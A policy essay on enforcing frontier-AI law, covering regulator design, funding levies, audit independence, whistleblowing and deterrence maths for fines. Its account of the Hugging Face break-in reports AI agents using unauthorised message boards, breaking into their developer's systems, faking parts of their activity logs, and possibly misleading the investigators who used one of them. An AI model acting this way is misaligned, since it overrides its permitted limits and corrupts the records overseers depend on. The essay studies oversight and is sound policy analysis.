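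A legislature could protect a central authority by keeping trade negotiators out of decisions to open cases. The head of enforcement could serve a fixed term, take no instructions on individual cases, and publish reasons for closing any investigation. Ministers or commissioners could still set general priorities, but they could not quietly drop a case against one company in return for lower tariffs.

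### If the authority does nothing

A central authority is also a single point of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that one well-staffed authority would act on 60% of serious breaches, while each of three smaller ones would act on only 40%. If the smaller authorities decided independently, at least one of them would act on 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the breaches. Real authorities are not independent, because they read the same news, may all lack the same evidence, and may each wait for another to act first. Three investigations of one breach also waste staff time and may produce contradictory orders.

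The one-stop-shop has few of the benefits of either arrangement. Europe pays for dozens of data protection authorities, but a case against a company based in Dublin depends mainly on one of them, which only its own country funds.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in shows why a second authority can be useful. In California, the Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report, but the Attorney General could still open an investigation. In Europe, the legislator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to Gao, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The AI Office may have had weak grounds to act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk's summary of the New York Times report notes. But if its grounds were strong and it did nothing, no national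 authority could have used the Act's powers over general-purpose models in its place.

The scientific panel can already send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, after which the Office may evaluate the model. A stronger safeguard would require the Office to answer each alert within, say, 30 days, either by opening an investigation or by publishing its reasons for declining. If the Office failed to answer, a designated national authority could open the investigation and use the Office's experts. This would keep the technical staff together and prevent the Office from blocking a case by not responding.

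### Making developers pay for supervision

A levy on developers would make the authority less dependent on the annual budget. It would also be cheap for the companies. If ten developers shared the AI Office's €46.5 million equally, each would pay €4.65 million a year. By comparison, Christoph calculates that the maximum fine on Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

An authority funded by fees from so few companies may become reluctant to upset them, particularly if one could cut its income by leaving the market. To limit this risk, the legislature can set the total fees each year based on the cost of supervision and divide them by a formula that neither the companies nor the authority's managers control. If one company left, the others would pay more and the authority's income would stay the same. Fines should go to the general treasury, because an authority that kept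 them would have a financial reason to punish, as Bulgaria's data protection authority may have had.

A levy on AI developers needs a formula that also covers those that spend more than they earn. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee of at most 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A levy based on turnover or on the computing power used in training would avoid this problem. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees under the Act, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. Writing the formula into the statute would remove that ground for a challenge.

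## Finding out what companies have done

An authority with good staff and strong powers still has to find out what happened inside a company. The company can report on itself, the authority can send inspectors, an outside auditor can examine the company, or an employee can come forward. Complaints from the public, which lead to most data protection cases, will rarely help with a model that the developer never releases.

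| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | What the company knows and is willing to disclose | Breaches it hides, overlooks or considers not reportable | Often the regulator's only regular information |
| Inspection | Records, systems and staff's answers on the day of the visit | Conduct between visits, and records nobody thought to request | Useful if inspectors may enter and can interpret the logs |
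| Third-party audit | Whether technical records match the company's promises | Anything outside the agreed scope | Useful if the auditor can see every model, not a selection |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden decisions, and where the evidence is | Breaches that no employee noticed or dared to report | May be the first sign that a model exists |

Regulators of frontier developers currently depend mostly on self-reporting. SB 53 requires companies to send California quarterly summaries of internal risks, but these contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, as Kwon and Casper point out, and the law provides no independent way to verify them. The law also doesn't define which changes to an internal model require an update between reports. Engineers can retrain such a model or connect it to new tools at any time, so an accurate summary may be out of date within weeks. At the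 August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on third-party audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most audit markets. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

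Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.
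- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors under the old system often reported false results. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, with most readings just below it. When engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come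 only from better firms joining.

Honest audits also reduced pollution, but they brought few plants into compliance. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11, because a few comparison plants had extreme readings, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

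That pattern matches how the regulator punished plants, since it kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had ignored them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. A legislature that copied only one part, such as the central fund, might not get the same results.

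### More inspections or better-aimed ones

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) also tested whether the Gujarat regulator could achieve more with extra inspections of its own. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits went to the wrong plants, because random visits found fewer extreme violators and this regulator punished smaller violations less. When officials chose where to go, they inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those they expected to be dirtiest. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections targeted by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the officials had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions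 further.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no evidence of harm to employment, sales or firms' survival.

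Despite its title, the study was not quite an experiment. The researchers did not know the full list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they had to construct their own comparison group. For that reason, a US Department of Labor review rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

The two studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their results. The Californian firms all belonged to high-injury industries, and the comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study mostly measured the effect of one visit against none. In Gujarat, the extra visits were added to an existing programme. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) note in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* that reviews of workplace inspections have found that the first visit has the largest effect on compliance. Pooling results across studies, they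 estimate that the risk of injury is 25% lower in inspected workplaces, but the plausible range is 3% to 43%, and most of the underlying studies are observational.

If AI developers respond similarly, a regulator would gain most from its first thorough inspection of each developer. It could inspect every large developer, so it would only have to choose which models and tests to examine at each one. It should choose most of these based on its suspicions, since targeting worked in Gujarat, and the rest at random so that the developer cannot predict them.

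Random rechecks can be surprisingly powerful if cheating is widespread. Suppose a developer reports ten safety tests and has faked three of them. If the regulator repeats two at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the fakes is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.53

and with a third recheck the chance rises to about 71%. A single fake among the ten would be much harder to find, with a 20% chance from two rechecks.

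Rechecking a model's test results is harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions. The developer has to keep the exact version it tested, because the current one may behave differently. Scores on the same test can also vary with the instructions and tools the model receives. A discrepancy would justify questions, but it would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false pollution reading.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

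After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one came from Redwood Research, another research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation unusually openly.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. When the three pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. This is much better access than outsiders normally get, and without it the public would know far less about what the agents did.

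OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July 2026. Those 18 days left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate within that period. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

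The investigators agreed not to examine:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security compromise extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to fix its causes;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training.

An enforcement authority would need most of these answers to decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The investigation could establish a lot about the agents but very little about the managers. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

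The investigators also could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether anything important had been removed, and it wrote that nothing important had been, other than what the text points out.

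METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and says it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. The Gujarat auditors faced a cruder version of the same problem, because they also needed companies to want them back. Nothing suggests that METR misreported anything, but an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on being invited again.

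The evidence was also less reliable than evidence from a factory. Agents had faked parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials. The material was far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Future auditors will need logs that the models under investigation cannot alter, and preferably analysis tools from a different supplier.

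The Decoder reported that, before this investigation began, METR had proposed that AI companies routinely log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. A permanent log would let an investigator see earlier warnings without asking the company to extend the period under review.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate the auditors but let developers decide whether to be audited.

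SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the framework, "independent verification organizations" assess AI models and systems. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

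AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. According to the bill's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, people working on an audit may not negotiate for or accept a job with the company they are auditing. An auditor must turn down an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not retaliate against its own employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

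Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes the registry as preparation for audits "should such auditing be required by law in the future". Without such a requirement, a developer with something to hide can choose not to hire an auditor, so the companies that volunteer may be the ones with the least to fear. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but called the Californian laws a step in the right direction.

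California has repeatedly considered going further. Legislators removed audit requirements from a bill on health-care AI and a bill on companion chatbots, as they did with SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill.

The Illinois audits, which become compulsory in 2028, will be a better test. Auditors will have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. They must report material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The Attorney General can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. However, the developer hires the auditor, which was the central weakness of the old system in Gujarat, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Illinois could address this by having a public body assign the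 auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

### Protecting employees who come forward

Auditors have to know what to ask for, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

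The second ground does not depend on a breach, so an employee can warn the state about a dangerous model even if the event falls below the threshold for a critical safety incident. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An ordinary engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law but is less help to those who see a danger that no statute forbids. New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections when Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026.

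The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. The Office can send them follow-up questions through the encrypted system without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the Act, so member states must protect people who report them from retaliation. But many of the largest developers' employees work in California, where a European ban on retaliation offers limited protection.

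Whistleblowing also depends on someone having seen the breach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer employees may witness a breach, and logs of what the agents did will matter more.

### Trade secrets, security and a shortage of auditors

Developers can reasonably object that an auditor might leak valuable information about how they build their models. The usual answer is to require auditors to keep that information confidential, with exceptions for the authorities. Under a 2025 version of California's registry bill, described in the analysis *AB 1405*, auditors could disclose a company's confidential information without its permission only in listed cases, such as a court-enforceable subpoena or an official inquiry from a regulator. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement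 in which evaluators could not copy or disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns, including any about how the developer treated them. Public reports can leave out technical details as long as the regulator receives the complete version. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from its models' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others, so the limit reduced the evidence available to the public but did not prevent publication.

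Security is a stronger objection, because every additional person with access gives thieves another route to the model. The METR investigation suggests that auditors can do much of their work on the company's premises without taking a copy of the model away. Some risk remains, because the investigators needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's usual cybersecurity filters, which interfered with the analysis. An audit law should therefore set security standards for auditors, and perhaps require background checks, rather than let developers refuse access whenever they consider it risky.

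The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few qualified auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked common procedures, professional rules and the resources for such complex work. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but METR's reliance on an untrustworthy AI assistant suggests that their objection has some merit.

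Auditors are scarce partly because audits aren't compulsory, and few people train for work that companies don't have to buy. When the experiment in Gujarat offered auditors guaranteed work at a fee that covered the costs, more volunteered than it could use. Those auditors already had the necessary skills, so AI auditing will take longer to grow, but at first it has to serve only a handful of large developers. Anthropic has suggested licensing evaluators and supporting them with government money or a common fund, which would also make them less dependent on any one developer.

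### A checklist for judging independence

An auditor can be honest and still depend on the company it audits. These questions help to show how much.

1. **Who chose the auditor?** Assignment by a public body is best. A developer that can replace its auditor every year can look for a lenient one.
2. **Who pays, and is it enough?** The fee should come from a common fund, cover the real cost of the work and stay the same whether the findings are good or bad.
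3. **What else does the auditor want from the company?** Consulting contracts, shares, free computing, future jobs and the next invitation all count.
4. **Who set the scope?** The auditor should be able to follow the evidence to earlier dates, other models and decisions by managers.
5. **Who selected the evidence?** An auditor that can search the company's records, including those on internal models, does not have to trust the company's selection.
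6. **Who controls the report?** The company may ask to remove secrets for stated reasons, but the regulator should receive the full text, and the public should learn what kind of material is missing.
7. **Does anyone check the auditor?** A second team should repeat a random sample of the work without warning.
8. **What happens after a false report or an unwelcome one?** Auditors should lose their registration for the first, and the company should have no power to dismiss them for the second.

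## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking the rule

Catching a company achieves little if the company would willingly pay the penalty again. Its willingness depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from the breach, and on how likely the company thinks it is to have to pay.

### When a breach stops paying

The reasoning comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of Gary Becker's 1968 essay, in which offenders weigh the benefits of an offence against its costs as they would with any other choice. Suppose a breach earns a company an amount G, and there is a probability p that the company will later pay a penalty F. It keeps G − F if it has to pay and G if it escapes, so on average it receives

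p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

Breaking the rule is unprofitable when the expected penalty, pF, is larger than the gain, G. The authority therefore has to keep the chance of punishment, p, above G/F, where F is the size of the penalty. This chance covers every step from detecting the breach to collecting the penalty.

Two adjustments make the formula more realistic. A company can invest the money while it waits to pay, and it cannot pay more than it has. If r is the yearly return on its money, t the number of years before it pays, and W the most it could pay, the breach stops paying when

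p × (the smaller of F and W) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > G

For a company that earns 15% a year on its money, a fine it pays after five years costs about half as much as one it pays today. A legislature can cancel most of the advantage of paying late by charging interest at a commercial rate from the date of the breach.

The formula assumes that a company cares only about averages, so that a 10% chance of losing $100 million is as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its size. In his model, this is true of offenders who like taking risks. A loss-making start-up may act as if it likes risk, because its owners keep the gains if a gamble succeeds but cannot lose more than they invested.

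### A worked example

The breach in this example is invented, and the calculation is only illustrative. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its latest monthly sales multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Suppose a company of that size skips a safety test to release a model sooner, and the early release brings in an extra 5% of one month's revenue. The gain is

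$50 billion ÷ 12 × 0.05 ≈ $208 million

If a company gains $208 million by breaking a rule, a single $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 would take back less than half of 1% of the gain, so it could not deter the breach even if the company were certain to pay. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That fine would deter the breach if the chance of punishment exceeded about 14% (208 ÷ 1,500).

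However, the European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* bases the cap on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts that Garfinkle (2026) discusses in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. A fine decided in 2026 could therefore be at most $392 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 53% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. If the company spent five years on appeals without owing interest, the fine would cost it about $195 million in today's money, which is less than the gain.

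Last year's revenue understates the size of a fast-growing company. RTÉ reported that by the end of 2025 OpenAI's sales were running at $21.4 billion a year, 64% more than it had earned in the whole year. EU competition law has a similar cap on fines, based on turnover in the year before the decision. If the AI Act's cap is read the same way, it would catch up during a slow case, because a fine decided in 2028 would depend on turnover in 2027.

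| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $208 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| New York's RAISE Act, two violations | $4 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act as first signed, two violations | $40 million | Cannot deter |
| AI Act, 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | $392 million | 53% |
| AI Act, 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 14% |
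| GDPR, 4% of $50 billion | $2 billion | 10% |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in March 2026 cut both maximums by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Even the original penalties would not have deterred this breach unless the state could prove at least eight violations.

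The real gain could be smaller than $208 million, because extra revenue is not profit and OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. It could also be much larger. Garfinkle reports that investors last valued the company at $852 billion, so if releasing a model ahead of a rival raised that valuation by 0.1%, the owners would gain $852 million. The fine on $50 billion of revenue would then deter only if the chance of punishment were above 57%, and the fine on 2025 revenue would not deter even if punishment were certain.

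A 14% chance may be hard to achieve. In the earlier example of 1,000 breaches, about 17% ended in a paid penalty, which would be just enough. With weaker detection, the share fell below 5%. The fine would have to be about $4.3 billion, nearly 9% of revenue, to have the same effect at that rate.

### How the law counts violations

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets SB 53's penalties "per violation" but gives no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer skips one promised test and uses the model for 30 days before anyone notices. A court could find a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or one for each day, with a maximum of $30 million. It could also count one violation per model, or one per published statement that the developer had followed its framework.

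Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, explicitly treats each day of a breach as a separate violation and sets a penalty of $5,000 for each (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). A company that broke that law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If SB 53 counted days in the same way, a year-long breach could cost $365 million, and a 57% chance of punishment would deter the company in the example. Daily counting also gives a company a reason to end a breach it has already begun. It works less well for a brief breach, such as making a false statement, unless the law counts each day the statement goes uncorrected.

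The AI Act has no such multiplier, but its list of punishable acts is broader. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to hand over information, giving misleading answers, denying access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. These fines have the same 3% cap as fines for the original breach. If the cap for obstruction were much lower, a company could save money by hiding the evidence. But the Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which SB 53's penalty clause does not require.

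### Taking back the profit

Legislators could avoid arguing about turnover by tying the penalty to the gain. American federal criminal law, for instance, allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained. A fine of twice the gain deters if the chance of punishment is above one half, and a fine of ten times the gain deters if the chance is above one tenth. The gain is hard to prove, however, because nobody can observe what a developer would have earned if it had released a model three weeks later.

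California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes to the company's business practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

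If the suit succeeds, the company could lose far more than SB 53's maximum, and the court could control what the company does next. But surrendering profits is a weak deterrent on its own, because a company that loses only its gain when caught, and keeps it otherwise, still comes out ahead on average unless punishment is certain.

### Evidence that penalties change conduct

The formula predicts that a fine will also influence other companies, because they learn that the authority is willing to punish. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tested this on American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's tougher reputation, so a study of only the fined mills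 would have missed most of the benefit. Non-monetary sanctions, such as formal notices, had no detectable effect.

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) measured the effect of publicizing penalties. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually around $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar breaches, so Johnson could compare what happened around each group. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

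Both studies concern industries with many similar sites and regular inspections, where managers may hear about a penalty at a nearby site and realise they could be next. The few frontier developers already watch each other closely, so news of a penalty would reach all of them. But a press release adds little when newspapers are already covering the incident. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was heavily publicised before any authority had punished anyone.

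Evidence on GDPR fines is thinner and tends to measure investors' reactions. Adrian Ford and colleagues, in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (2023), found that companies' share prices fell by about 1% on average in the days after a fine, a loss in market value that was usually much larger than the fine itself. Such losses could add to deterrence, but they do not show whether the companies changed how they handled personal data.

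Meta's conduct after its €390 million fine in January 2023 is more informative, though it is only one case. By April, the company had stopped using its terms of service to justify personalised advertising and switched to another disputed legal ground, its "legitimate interests". It did not offer European users a choice between consenting and paying for a subscription until November, after Norway's temporary ban and the European Data Protection Board's decision to extend it. The fine and accompanying order changed the company's legal argument, but the threat of losing the business seems to have had a greater effect.

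### The $5 billion Facebook penalty

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, now Meta, for breaking a 2012 privacy order. It was by far the largest privacy penalty any authority had imposed, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

The FTC's majority pointed out that the penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. That is three times the AI Act's percentage. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the board and an independent assessor, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to personally certify compliance at regular intervals. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that Facebook had probably gained more from its violations than it was paying, and objected that the settlement protected executives from liability.

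The rise in Facebook's share price when the amount leaked, which critics often mention, is weaker evidence than it seems that the penalty was too small. The company had already told investors to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the news removed their uncertainty. The price might have risen even if the penalty was large enough to deter future breaches.

Whether the company then complied is also disputed. In 2023 the FTC alleged that it had failed to comply fully with the new order and proposed stricter terms. Meta called the move a political stunt. If the allegation is right, the $5 billion penalty did not secure full compliance. It may still have led Facebook to break fewer rules and other companies to be more careful, but nobody can observe how they would have behaved without it.

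### Why fines cannot cover a catastrophe

A fine can outweigh the gain from skipping a test, but it cannot match the harm if the untested model then helps someone start a pandemic. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety measures. At that rate, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, about 15 times OpenAI's last valuation. Once the damages exceed everything a company owns, its owners lose nothing more if the disaster is worse.

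The limit on what owners can lose distorts safety decisions long before any disaster. Suppose an $852 billion company could remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a million deaths. The precaution would be worth up to $13 billion to society. But the owners' expected loss is at most one thousandth of the company's value, or $852 million, so on financial grounds alone they would spend no more than that. Executives have other reasons to avoid killing a million people, including concern for their own lives, but they may also underestimate the risk, and fines do not correct that mistake.

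A penalty that applies whenever a company skips the test, even if nothing goes wrong, only has to exceed the gain from skipping it, and the company can usually afford to pay that much. Fines may still have a limited effect on a business that spends its investors' money and expects to lose billions anyway. The $392 million maximum fine in the worked example is just over 1% of OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

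### Withdrawal, personal liability, deletion and insurance

Withdrawing a model from the market can hurt a company quickly, because the company loses current sales rather than a share of last year's. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $137 million a day. If a quarter of that came from the EU, a full suspension there would cancel the $208 million gain in just over six days. The loss would be smaller if customers could switch to the developer's older models. Withdrawal also reduces the danger directly, which a fine does not. But it disrupts hospitals, businesses and others that depend on the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also does not affect a model that the company uses only internally, so the law would need a separate power to stop internal use.

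California's and New York's laws are weaker here. According to Cooley, New York's original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. It would have made it easier for a state court to justify taking a model off the market.

Personal liability targets the people who make the decision. Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the executive who approved the early release may have collected a bonus and left. In a 2022 case against the alcohol delivery service Drizly, the FTC proposed an order that would require the chief executive to set up a data security programme at future companies he moved to. Prison is harsher and does not depend on what the offender can afford, though Becker points out that it costs the public money, while a fine only transfers it.

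The main problem with personal liability is working out who was responsible. Hundreds of people may contribute to a release, and a company could have a junior safety officer sign the papers. Good safety staff might then refuse the job. A law could reduce these risks by requiring the chief executive or another named senior manager to approve each release, and by punishing only those who knew of the breach or deliberately avoided finding out. It would also have to stop the company from reimbursing personal fines.

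The FTC has ordered companies to delete models they built with unlawfully obtained data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, required the company to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Deletion removes the gain from breaking the rule, and it suits cases where the data were unlawful from the start. It is harder to justify for a frontier model whose developer skipped a test, since the model may turn out to be safe. Suspending use until the developer runs the test would usually be enough. Deletion is also difficult to verify if copies exist, and the developer may already have used the model's output to train a successor.

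Mandatory insurance can encourage precautions before an accident happens, because an insurer that might have to pay for one has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor precautions. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, in return for a limit on their total liability. But AI insurers have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and they would probably refuse to cover the largest losses. Insurance could make developers pay for medium-sized accidents that would otherwise bankrupt them, but no one could compensate for the worst ones.

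### When a penalty is too large to use

If a company responds only to p multiplied by F, the state could save money by investigating almost nobody and imposing a very large fine on the few it caught. But with a 1% chance of punishment, deterring the $208 million breach would take a fine of nearly $21 billion. OpenAI's entire revenue in 2025 was less than that, so the company might be unable to pay.

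A second obstacle is that people may refuse to impose such a penalty. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for less serious crimes, though the penalty was seldom carried out. A regulator might similarly hesitate to bankrupt a popular company over one missing test. In that case the chance of punishment falls as the penalty rises. If an authority has a 60% chance of imposing a $400 million fine but only a 14% chance of imposing a $1.5 billion fine, the expected costs are $240 million and $210 million, so the smaller fine deters more.

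European data protection authorities have imposed very large fines, but well below the maximum. The largest under the GDPR is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, a little over a quarter of what the 4% cap allowed. If the Commission similarly imposed a quarter of the AI Act's maximum on a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine would be $375 million. The chance of punishment needed to deter the breach would then rise from 14% at the maximum fine to 56%.

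Uniformly severe penalties also encourage companies that have broken one rule to commit worse violations. If missing a reporting deadline carries the same penalty as concealing a dangerous model, a company that has already missed the deadline has little to lose by concealing the model too. SB 53 is right to make the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, but its cap is too low to allow much difference between the penalties for minor and grave violations.

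A high cap with a published method for setting fines below it would reduce both problems. The regulator could divide the estimated gain by the estimated chance that a breach of that kind is punished. For the $208 million gain and a 25% chance, the fine would be about $833 million. Both estimates would be rough, and the company would dispute them, but a judge could see why the fine was so large. If the regulator improved its detection, it could then impose smaller fines without weakening deterrence.

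## Deciding when to persuade and when to punish

An authority that can prove a breach and impose a worthwhile penalty still has to decide whether to punish the company. Developers may stop volunteering information if it fines every company for every fault, but if it only gives advice, they learn that they can break the law without being punished. Responsive regulation, which the EU's AI Office broadly follows, is the best-known way to make this choice.

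### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's measures in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation. The regulator moves up when the company doesn't cooperate and back down when it does. The pyramid narrows because most cases should end near the bottom.

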